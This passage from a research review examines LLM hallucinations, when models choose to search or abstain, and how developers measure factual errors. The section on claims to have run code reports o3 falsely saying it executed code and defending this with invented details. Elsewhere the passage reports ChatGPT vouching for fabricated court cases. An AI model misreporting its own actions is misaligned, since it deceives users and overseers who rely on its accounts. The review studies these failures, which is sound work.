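Mistral Small's failure to search therefore led to many more unanswered questions than wrong answers. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that the model detected gaps in its knowledge but did not search to fill them, though they add that a general tendency to abstain would produce the same results. That alternative seems unlikely, because in the runs without search none of the five models abstained on more than 0.5% of the common-knowledge questions.

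The models searched more often when a news question contained a time cue, such as "recent", "November" or a year. About 58% of the news questions had such a cue, but only one of the 200 common-knowledge questions did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a cue and 82% of those without one. The figures were 99% and 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and 34% and 2% for Mistral Small.

Because of these cues, the results are better than they would be on many everyday questions. All the facts that the models were unlikely to have learned came from the news, so the test has no questions about old but obscure facts, such as "What does PGGB stand for?" That question contains no word that suggests a need for recent information. A model that had learned to search for news, but not to search when it lacks the answer, could do well on this test and still invent an expansion for PGGB.

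Pathirage and Srijomkwan list several problems with the comparison, including differences in the models' prompts. Most models were told to search only for current information or obscure facts they did not know, but a coding error left this instruction out of GPT-5 mini's prompt. Grok 4 Fast received it along with a stray sentence about invoices. The instruction can't fully explain Mistral Small's low search rate, since Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% of the news questions despite it. It also can't fully explain the effect of time cues, which appeared in GPT-5 mini without the instruction.

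The researchers also had no reliable record of when some models searched. A bug made their indicator for Gemini 2.5 Flash show a search on every question, so they excluded it from comparisons. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently searched on 64% of the news questions but then abstained on most of them, sometimes because the date seemed to be in the future. The researchers suspect that its search results did not always reach the final answer. The other three indicators looked plausible when they inspected the code, but they had not saved the raw responses needed to check them.

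Some of the questions were faulty as well. A few referred to "the article" without naming it, and one answer depended on 18 November 2025 being a Sunday, when it was a Tuesday. Such faults probably explain some of the cases, roughly 12% of news questions, in which GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched and still abstained. These problems are unlikely to account for all of a gap as large as 90% versus 20%, but the results apply to particular products from 2025, not to language models in general.

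### Overuse by default

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in the open models they tested in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They built a benchmark called When2Tool, in which an agent might need a tool because it cannot do a calculation, does not know a fact, or cannot follow a long procedure without making a mistake.

Each kind of task comes in easy, medium and hard versions. Among the factual questions, an easy one is when people first landed on the Moon, a medium one is about the Treaty of Tordesillas, and a hard one is when the Accord of Velmorath was signed. The accord is fictional and exists only in the benchmark's database, so no model can know the date from training. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models averaged 69.4% accuracy on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones.

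When the prompt gave no advice about tools, the models made about 2,100 to 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, although it could do about three-quarters of them without tools. Sun and colleagues also cite the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, as an example of overuse, with 864 calls on the easy tasks. That example is less convincing because this model got only 37% of the easy tasks right without tools, so it needed many of those calls.

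Telling Qwen3-4B that tools are expensive and that it should use them sparingly cut its calls from 2,118 to 484, but its accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points. The model had also skipped calls it needed. Sun and colleagues divided the lost accuracy by the average number of calls saved per task. For each call saved per task, the model lost 17.3 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. A milder instruction to use tools "only if necessary" changed the models' behaviour very little.

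The two Llama models were exceptions. When told to use tools sparingly, Llama-3.1-8B made 23% fewer calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 22% fewer, while their accuracy rose by one or two points. Apparently, so many of their calls had been pointless that even a crude instruction cut mostly pointless ones.

Asking the models to think first about whether they needed a tool helped only partly. Qwen3-14B lost less accuracy on easy tasks, but skipping calls on hard tasks still lowered its accuracy a lot. Both Llama models wrote that they intended to call a tool but almost never produced a valid request. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. An agent that says it will search but doesn't may be worse for a user than one that never mentions searching.

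### Reading the need for a tool from activations

Sun and colleagues then looked for a better signal inside the models. They ran each model without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it. They trained a probe on 900 labelled tasks to predict these labels from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

On new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, so 89–96% of the time it ranked a random task that needed a tool above a random one that didn't.

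The researchers used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, and the model wrote the rest. If the probe's estimate of the need for a tool was below a threshold, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it began "I need to use a tool for this question." The model could still do the opposite of what this sentence said. Across the six models, this method cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly cut a similar number of calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

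The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Accuracy by default | Accuracy with the probe | Calls by default | Calls with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 4,377 | 2,871 |

The probe was also more useful than the models' own statements about their abilities. One test replaced the probe's estimate with Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "no" when asked whether it could solve each task without tools. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 90.4% for the probe. Fine-tuning the same model on 900 examples of when to use a tool raised its accuracy to 91.3% but did not reduce its calls. With 6,000 examples, it made slightly more calls than before.

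The signal can also correct underuse. On 450 tasks that each required a chain of three steps, Llama-3.3-70B made only 985 calls by default and got 62.4% right. With the probe, it made 82% more calls and got 80.3% right. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 40.2% to 60.2% with 35% more calls. These results matter more for factual errors than the savings do, because the models had skipped calls they needed.

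The paper's title claims that agents "already know" when to call tools, which goes further than the evidence. Hard tasks often contain features that easy ones lack, such as twelve-digit numbers or names like Velmorath, and a probe could detect those features without detecting anything about what the model knows. The probe still scored at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty level, so it does more than recognize the level. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the probe is independent of surface cues.

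The probe gave weaker results on real questions. Sun and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B on six public question sets, with a search engine as the tool. Without retraining, its AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. Retraining it on each set raised the top score to 0.84, although one set scored only 0.64. The retrained probes cut searches by 6% to 56%. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on HotpotQA and fell by 2.8 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each test had only 250 questions, and the published comparison uses the best threshold for each set, so the savings in a real product would probably be smaller.

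### When reasoning takes the place of a search

Agents that reason at length can also skip a search by settling the question in the reasoning trace. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which one copy of Qwen3-8B plans the work and passes tasks to others that search the web, run code or read files. Turning on reasoning in the planner reduced the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1.

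Most of this reduction was useful, as the planner mostly stopped using tools where reasoning was enough. Accuracy rose on four of the five benchmarks, including a set of competition mathematics problems where it went from 20% to 55% while tool calls dropped to zero. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several linked facts, the system kept searching heavily and accuracy rose from 11% to 14%.

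Żywot and colleagues also describe cases where reasoning made things worse. In one, the planner concluded that it could not access an online document and gave up without searching. In another, it settled on a guess and wrote a search query to confirm it, while the version without reasoning used a neutral query and found the answer at once. In a third, the planner did a computation in its reasoning trace and confidently gave the wrong result, while the version without reasoning ran code and got it right.

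The paper doesn't report how often this happens. The cases resemble gpt-oss-20b's trace about John Mylopoulos, in which the model "cross-checked" a date against sources it could not read. Żywot and colleagues' system did have tools available, so the agent's false certainty also kept it from running a check that would have worked.

### Credit for each step

Prompts and probes do not change the model's weights. Reinforcement learning does, and it can change how readily a model searches, but the usual reward for a right final answer does not distinguish useful searches from pointless ones in the same run. If a run includes one of each, a method such as GRPO makes both more likely when the final answer is right and less likely when it is wrong.

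Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, divide the credit more finely with a method called CARL. It splits each run at the points where the model uses a tool:

1. The model writes a query and runs the search.
2. It reads the results and writes a short extract, which replaces the raw results in its input.
3. It repeats these steps if necessary, then gives its final answer.

At each boundary, an added part of the network called the *critic* estimates the chance that the run will end in a right answer. A step's credit is the change in that estimate. For the last step, the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) replaces the final estimate. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a failed run can contain both good and bad steps.

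| Point in the run | Estimated chance of a right answer | Credit for the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives the question | 0.30 | – |
| The search finds a page with the right date | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| The model's extract leaves out the date | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| The model gives a wrong answer | 0 (actual result) | −0.20 |

The three credits add up to −0.30, the difference between the result and the first estimate. A single score for the whole run would have discouraged every step, including the search, but CARL encourages the search and discourages the careless extract. When the model can answer a question from memory, the estimate starts high and a search hardly changes it. The search then earns almost no credit, so training does little to reinforce it.

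The method depends on the critic's estimates. Kumar and colleagues trained the critic in advance on 32,000 runs by the same model, after checking which questions the model could answer without tools in at least one of five attempts. By the end of training, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separated those questions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.93. It learned which questions that particular model could answer without tools, and the researchers repeated the process for a 3-billion-parameter version, whose critic reached 0.85.

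For comparison, they trained the same models with Search-R1, an existing method for teaching models to search, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions that require linking several facts.

| Measure | Search-R1 with PPO | CARL |
|---|---|---|
| Used a tool on questions beyond its memory | 95.4% | 97.8% |
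| Used a tool on questions within its memory | 82.6% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy on questions within its memory | 77.2% | 87.0% |

CARL's advantage on questions the model can answer from memory fits the idea that unnecessary searches cause errors as well as waste resources. It does not prove this, because the two models differ in other ways and might also have recalled different facts.

### Confident wrong answers after training

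Kumar and colleagues tested for factual errors more directly with 200 questions that the original model had failed in all five attempts without tools. They counted how often each version gave a confident wrong answer.

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | 62% | 68% |
| Original model, tools optional | 41% | 50% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 24% | 32% |
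| CARL | 9% | 14% |

Giving the original 7-billion-parameter model optional tools, including search, cut its confident errors by about a third. Training with Search-R1 removed about two-fifths of the remaining errors, and training with CARL removed nearly four-fifths.

The paper's accuracy figures imply that the CARL model answered only about 28% of such questions correctly across the three sets. With a confident-error rate of 9%, well over half of its responses were neither right nor confidently wrong. These may have been abstentions, hedged answers or unfinished runs, but the paper does not break them down. It is unclear why the model would have learned to abstain, since CARL's reward gives no credit for it. The order of the four versions is more informative than the exact rates.

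Kumar and colleagues write that the fall from 24% to 9% isolates the effect of crediting each step. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that comparisons between the methods do not isolate it, because CARL also rewrites search results and uses a different tool format. In a better test, they tied every step's credit to the final result and kept everything else in CARL the same. This lowered the smaller model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 48.0% to 40.9%. Crediting each step separately therefore improved accuracy, but the researchers did not report how often the model made confident errors in that test.

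### Errors that searching cannot fix

An agent can search at the right moment and still answer incorrectly. Two annotators examined 100 of the CARL model's errors on MuSiQue to find where each run failed.

| Where the run failed | Errors out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The search returned irrelevant passages | 48 |
| The model wrote a poor query | 14 |
| The model's extract left out a necessary fact | 16 |
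| The model combined the facts wrongly | 12 |
| The model had the right information but gave a wrong answer | 7 |
| Other | 3 |

The largest problem was missing information. The model used a search engine that matches keywords, which sometimes returned a page about a different person with a similar name. Replacing it with a commercial search service raised accuracy from 30.4% to 45.0% without further training, a larger gain (14.6 points) than CARL had made over Search-R1 on the same questions (8.3 points). Reading more results helped much less. Accuracy was 32.6% with five passages instead of three, and 30.8% with seven, because the extra text no longer fitted well into the model's short extracts.

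The next problem was that agents misread sources. In one run, the model had to find when a film's director was born. It retrieved a passage with both the director's name and year of birth but extracted only the name. A user who saw that the agent had found the right page might reasonably trust the answer too much. The HalluHard results suggest that models with search have the same weakness, since many of their claims went beyond what the cited source supported.

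Searching can produce worse results than relying on memory. In one of Żywot and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had the right value of an identifier in memory, but a web search returned a different one, which the system used in a calculation. In another, the searches found nothing and the system gave no answer, although the model without tools could answer from memory. Direct access to tools more than doubled the model's scores on MuSiQue and on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, but lowered its accuracy on GPQA's graduate-level science questions from 44.9% to 39.9%.

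Żywot and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to indiscriminate retrieval overriding correct knowledge. With 198 questions, a five-point drop is only about ten answers and could be chance. The larger Qwen3-32B also lost 6.5 points, which makes the explanation more believable, though individual examples can't show how much of the loss it accounts for. Popular myths pose a related risk because a web search may return pages that repeat them.

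After a search, an agent still has to decide whether to answer. Suppose it answers correctly after only 45% of its searches, as the CARL model did on MuSiQue with the commercial search service. The opening example deducts 3 points for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a search, so an agent that answered every question after searching would score an average of 0.45 − 1.65 − 0.10 = −1.30. If the agent found nothing convincing and said so instead of answering, it would lose only 0.1 points on that question.

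## Observations of deployed systems

Researchers chose the questions and tools in the search experiments, but users of deployed products ask whatever they like. Evidence about these products comes from developers' own tests, outside audits and reports of individual cases. The developers' tests are the strongest of the three because they count errors over a fixed set of questions, although the companies have an interest in the results. Most of these tests appear in a *system card*, a developer's report on a new model, including its abilities and risks.

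### Why o3 made more errors than o1

When OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on two tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA is an internal set of questions about people, based on public facts. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" appears to be the share of all questions that a model got wrong, so the table lists the share that were neither right nor wrong as abstentions.

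| Model | PersonQA: right | PersonQA: wrong | PersonQA: abstained | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI did not say whether the models could search. They almost certainly could not, because o3's SimpleQA score is close to the 54% that OpenAI later published for o3 without web access, and far below GPT-5-thinking's score with search.

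On PersonQA, o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 answered 63%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and that the cause needed more research.

OpenAI's o3 made more errors than o1 mostly because it was more willing to guess. Missing knowledge can't explain the increase, since o3 also got more questions right. Among the questions each model failed to get right, o1 gave a wrong answer 30% of the time, o3 80% and o4-mini 75%. Since o3 and o4-mini were about equally ready to guess, o4-mini's larger share of errors comes mainly from knowing less, as OpenAI expects of small models.

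The figures are consistent with the experiments in which reinforcement learning made models abstain less, but they don't show that it was the cause here. OpenAI did not publish results for o3 before and after a particular stage of training, and o3 differs from o1 in other ways. For example, o3 normally uses search and other tools while it reasons, so a test without them may put it at a disadvantage. PersonQA is also hard to assess from outside OpenAI. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, could not find more details of the test and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

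### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) tests the same models with and without a browsing tool, which makes it a more useful comparison. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT can browse by default, but that many requests from other companies' software reach the models without a browsing tool. Closed-book answers are therefore a normal part of using these models.

The prompts were requests for long answers. Those from LongFact were about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and those from FActScore were for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used o3 to list the factual claims in each answer, then look them up on the web in batches of ten. The table shows the share of claims that were wrong, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

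| Model | Concepts, off → on | Objects, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| GPT-4o (browsing off only) | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of the errors for both reasoning models. The theory of pretraining errors would predict this, because biographies are full of dates and other facts that follow no pattern. Browsing helped less with questions about concepts.

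Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking had a lower error rate on all three sets than o3 had with browsing. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when answering from memory, but the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better recall and how much from leaving out doubtful claims.

Without web access, o3 was not consistently more factual than GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace. Its error rate on biographies was more than four times GPT-4o's. But on SimpleQA, o3 did better, with 54% of answers right and 46% wrong, compared with 44% and 52% for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that o3 includes more details in long answers, while a short question requires only one fact from either model.

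The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was much smaller on short questions than on long answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of questions incorrectly, six percentage points fewer than o3. It answered 55% correctly and abstained on only about 5%, so it still usually guessed when it lacked the right answer to a hard question.

In the test closest to ordinary use, the models answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. Only 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses had at least one major error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. This improvement came with little loss of useful content, since gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 averaged 7.7. These figures imply an average of about 0.3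 wrong claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and about 1.1 for o3.

A language model with web access graded these claims, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75% of those they assessed. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the humans had missed. The large difference between the models is probably real, but the exact rates may be inaccurate. OpenAI didn't publish how often each model searched, so it is unclear how many errors came from memory and how many from misreading a source.

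### What changed in the system cards of 2026

The later cards use different tests, so it is hard to say how far error rates have fallen since 2025. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% of claims on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The original card gave 4.5% for prompts described similarly. Comparing GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8% with the older 4.5% would therefore greatly overstate the progress between the two models.

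To measure hallucinations for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI reran conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It counted how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. The section on hallucinations does not include PersonQA or a comparison with browsing on and off, and it does not specify whether the models could search.

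Flagged conversations are realistic, but testing on them exaggerates a new model's improvement over the models that produced them. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions wrong half the time, and a tester keeps only the 50 it got wrong. If the same model answers those 50 again, it will get about 25 right without having improved. OpenAI does not say which models produced the conversations, so those used to compare Sol with Astra may include some of Sol's own errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

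The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", with 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. This benchmark seems to measure how often a model misdescribes its own capabilities, since it is in the table of alignment results and the ratio between the two scores matches OpenAI's statement that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to do this. A low score would therefore be little evidence that Astra can correctly recall facts such as someone's birthday.

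Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that these rates had changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then returned to 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test setup. That is reasonable, but a few percentage points is a large change relative to a score of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI had not given the number of test items.

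Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, answered without search. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

This resembles the change from o1 to o3, but Mythos 5.1 added fewer wrong answers for each extra right one. Its net score barely moved, so the two increases must have been roughly equal, whereas o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones on PersonQA. Developers had therefore not simply trained the tendency to guess out of their models by September 2026. Anthropic released the next versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November.

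Google has published less about false answers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a large gain in recall, but accuracy doesn't show how many of the remaining 27.9% were false answers rather than abstentions. Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* criticized the company for withholding a figure that OpenAI and Anthropic provide. When Mashable asked about the missing figure, a Google spokesperson spoke of helpfulness, tone and flattery, and described factuality as an ongoing scientific effort. Artificial Analysis measured the low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models.

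### Claims to have run code or searched

An agent can also make false statements about its own work. In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code although it had no tool to do so. When testers questioned these claims, the model sometimes defended them with invented details, such as having run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. A web search would not have corrected these statements, because they were about what the model had done.

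Transluce suggested several causes. Rewarding correct final answers does not train a model to admit that it cannot do a task. The model may also have learned to use a code tool in training and continued to act as if it had one after the tool was gone. Finally, OpenAI's software removed earlier reasoning traces from the conversation, so when a user asked how the model had reached an answer, it had no record of its reasoning and may have produced a plausible account instead. Transluce could not test these explanations by retraining o3.

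OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. To measure the problem, OpenAI gave the models questions that required browsing, but disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. When it removed the images from questions about charts, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

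OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them, so its tests on such tasks resemble its training. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, up from 44% for o3. That smaller gain is probably a better guide to how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

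The problem has continued to shrink in newer models. OpenAI's Astra card describes a test with tasks that would normally need a search, but with the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. Anthropic's automated audit found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to misrepresent files or tool results, or to falsely claim to have finished a task. But it guessed more often on AA-Omniscience, so honesty about tools and caution about facts don't necessarily improve together.

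These observations fit Yin and colleagues' finding that models may invent a tool when they lack one. They also fit more than one of Transluce's explanations, because training on broken tools could reduce false claims whatever their cause.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so independent tests of deployed systems are valuable even when they are small. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran in 2026. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers by hand for accuracy, use of sources, timeliness, consistency and balance.

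Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive subjects. In the most consequential errors, some chatbots presented an old figure or policy as current, or described a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four. A person checking what support they are entitled to could easily act on such an answer.

Full Fact's summary of its findings does not separate answers that used a web search from answers that came from memory, and the errors alone are not enough to tell which were which. An outdated figure could come from training data that ended before the change, or from an old web page. An answer that changes overnight could reflect a different search result, a product update, or ordinary variation between answers from the same model. Mistakes about the four nations may not come from missing facts, since a model that can state each nation's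 rule could still leave out the distinction.

The benchmark is good evidence that these problems recur in products people use, but 22 questions are too few to establish a general error rate.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide the best-documented cases of harm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. When the airline argued that he had sued too late, his lawyers responded in March 2023 with a filing that cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines".

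One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find the case in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge the filing had falsely named as the author of a decision.

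ChatGPT generally had no web search when the lawyer used it, so it almost certainly answered without looking anything up. Asking it to confirm the case was not an independent check, and its reply resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues described. The lawyer could have checked the citation in a legal database within minutes.

Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI hallucinations had several hundred entries by late 2025. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, in an analysis quoted by Willison, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the US cases in the database. She connects this with the cost of lawyers, which leads people to rely on free or cheap AI tools.

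The database shows that the problem recurs and who it affects, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. A count of 1,000 bad filings would mean an error rate of 1% if people had used AI for 100,000 filings, but 0.01% if they had used it for ten million. The database also omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that someone removed before filing. The count could rise because models became less reliable, because more people used them, or because judges checked more carefully. The large share of self-represented people doesn't show that they are more careless than lawyers, since they may use AI more.

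Controlled tests give a better idea of how often models get citations wrong, though they don't show what went wrong in a particular filing. According to a news report reposted by Human Progress, GPT-5 without internet access invented or muddled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o.

Court records rarely include the model's settings or a log of its tool calls, so they usually don't show whether the model could search or whether it did. Even a complete log might show that the model never searched, but it wouldn't show whether the false citation came from a gap in the model's knowledge, a failure of recall or a reward for guessing.

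## Trials of methods that make models admit doubt

ChatGPT would have done less harm in *Mata v. Avianca* if it had told the lawyer that it wasn't sure the cases it invented were real. Developers say they want models to admit doubt in this way, and researchers have tried to make them do so without giving them a search tool. Researchers have compared a model's answers with one another, told the model how errors will be scored, or changed what training rewards.

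### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the spec, a model should express doubt whenever this would affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could cause serious harm. It should normally use phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages, and leave out doubtful details that aren't essential.

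An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a text. Under the guideline, for example, a model may give the hash of "hello" from memory because it appears in many programming tutorials, but for "gremlin" it should recommend a tool that computes hashes. A wrong hash breaks the guideline even if the model writes "I believe" before it, though omitting those words is worse.

Too much caution also breaks the guideline. On a hard mathematics problem, OpenAI objects to "This question is too hard for me" as well as to a confident wrong solution. It finds only "minor issues" with an answer that tries two approaches and admits that neither worked.

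Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to be "calibrated", which means acknowledging uncertainty or missing knowledge when relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

Neither document settles when a model should answer. OpenAI's ranking is consistent with either a small penalty for wrong answers, which would justify most guesses, or a large one, which would rule most of them out.

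Publishing a norm does not guarantee that models follow it, either. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-based parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. These scores combine honesty with tone, safety and following instructions, so a model can score high and still guess often. GPT-5 Thinking, for example, rarely abstained on SimpleQA.

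### Agreement between repeated answers

A made-up fact often changes when someone asks again, as Adam Kalai's birthday did. *Semantic entropy* measures how much the answers vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* used it to detect made-up answers. The method samples several answers to one question and groups those with the same meaning, so "1993" and "in 1993" count as one answer. If the groups make up shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the sample, the entropy is

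−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If six agree and the other four all differ in meaning, the entropy is about 1.23, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. A system can abstain whenever the entropy is above a chosen limit. This method doesn't need an outside source to check answers against, unlike selecting reasoning traces without false facts.

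Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler version on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers are consistent. The system returns the first answer if they are and abstains if they are not. The table compares this check with a single answer. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right, single → checked | Wrong, single → checked | Abstained, single → checked |
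|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the first three models' errors, but only a third of Opus 4.5's. Opus already abstained on a third of the questions, so it may have been more confident in many of its errors and made them both times.

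The check also withheld some right answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost ten for every 19 errors it avoided, which lowers its total score if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. The check is also slower and more expensive because the model has to answer twice and then compare the answers.

### Telling the model how errors count

On plain accuracy, the check made all four models look worse, so a developer who chose methods by that score would reject it.

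Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into each question, which they call an *open rubric*. In one version, they told the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. In another, abstaining earned half a point, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. They also adapted the check to the rule, so that when wrong answers carried no penalty, a model whose answers disagreed picked the better one instead of abstaining.

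| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score, no penalty stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, single → checked | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5, single → checked | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4, single → checked | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, single → checked | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

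Stating the scoring rule removes the conflict between accuracy and caution because a system can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when they do. The check then improves every model's score under both rules. Stating the rule also changed which of two models scored higher. With no rule stated, o4-mini scored 20.6% and the more cautious GPT-5-mini scored 16.0%. When the question told both to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%.

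The gains without a penalty are less impressive. They are one or two points, and they come from a different procedure that chooses between two answers. A developer who knew that only accuracy mattered could have used that procedure without an open rubric. With a penalty of 1, much of the benefit also comes from the check itself, which raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the question didn't mention a penalty.

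The models also did not adjust enough when the penalty for errors rose. They abstained more, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

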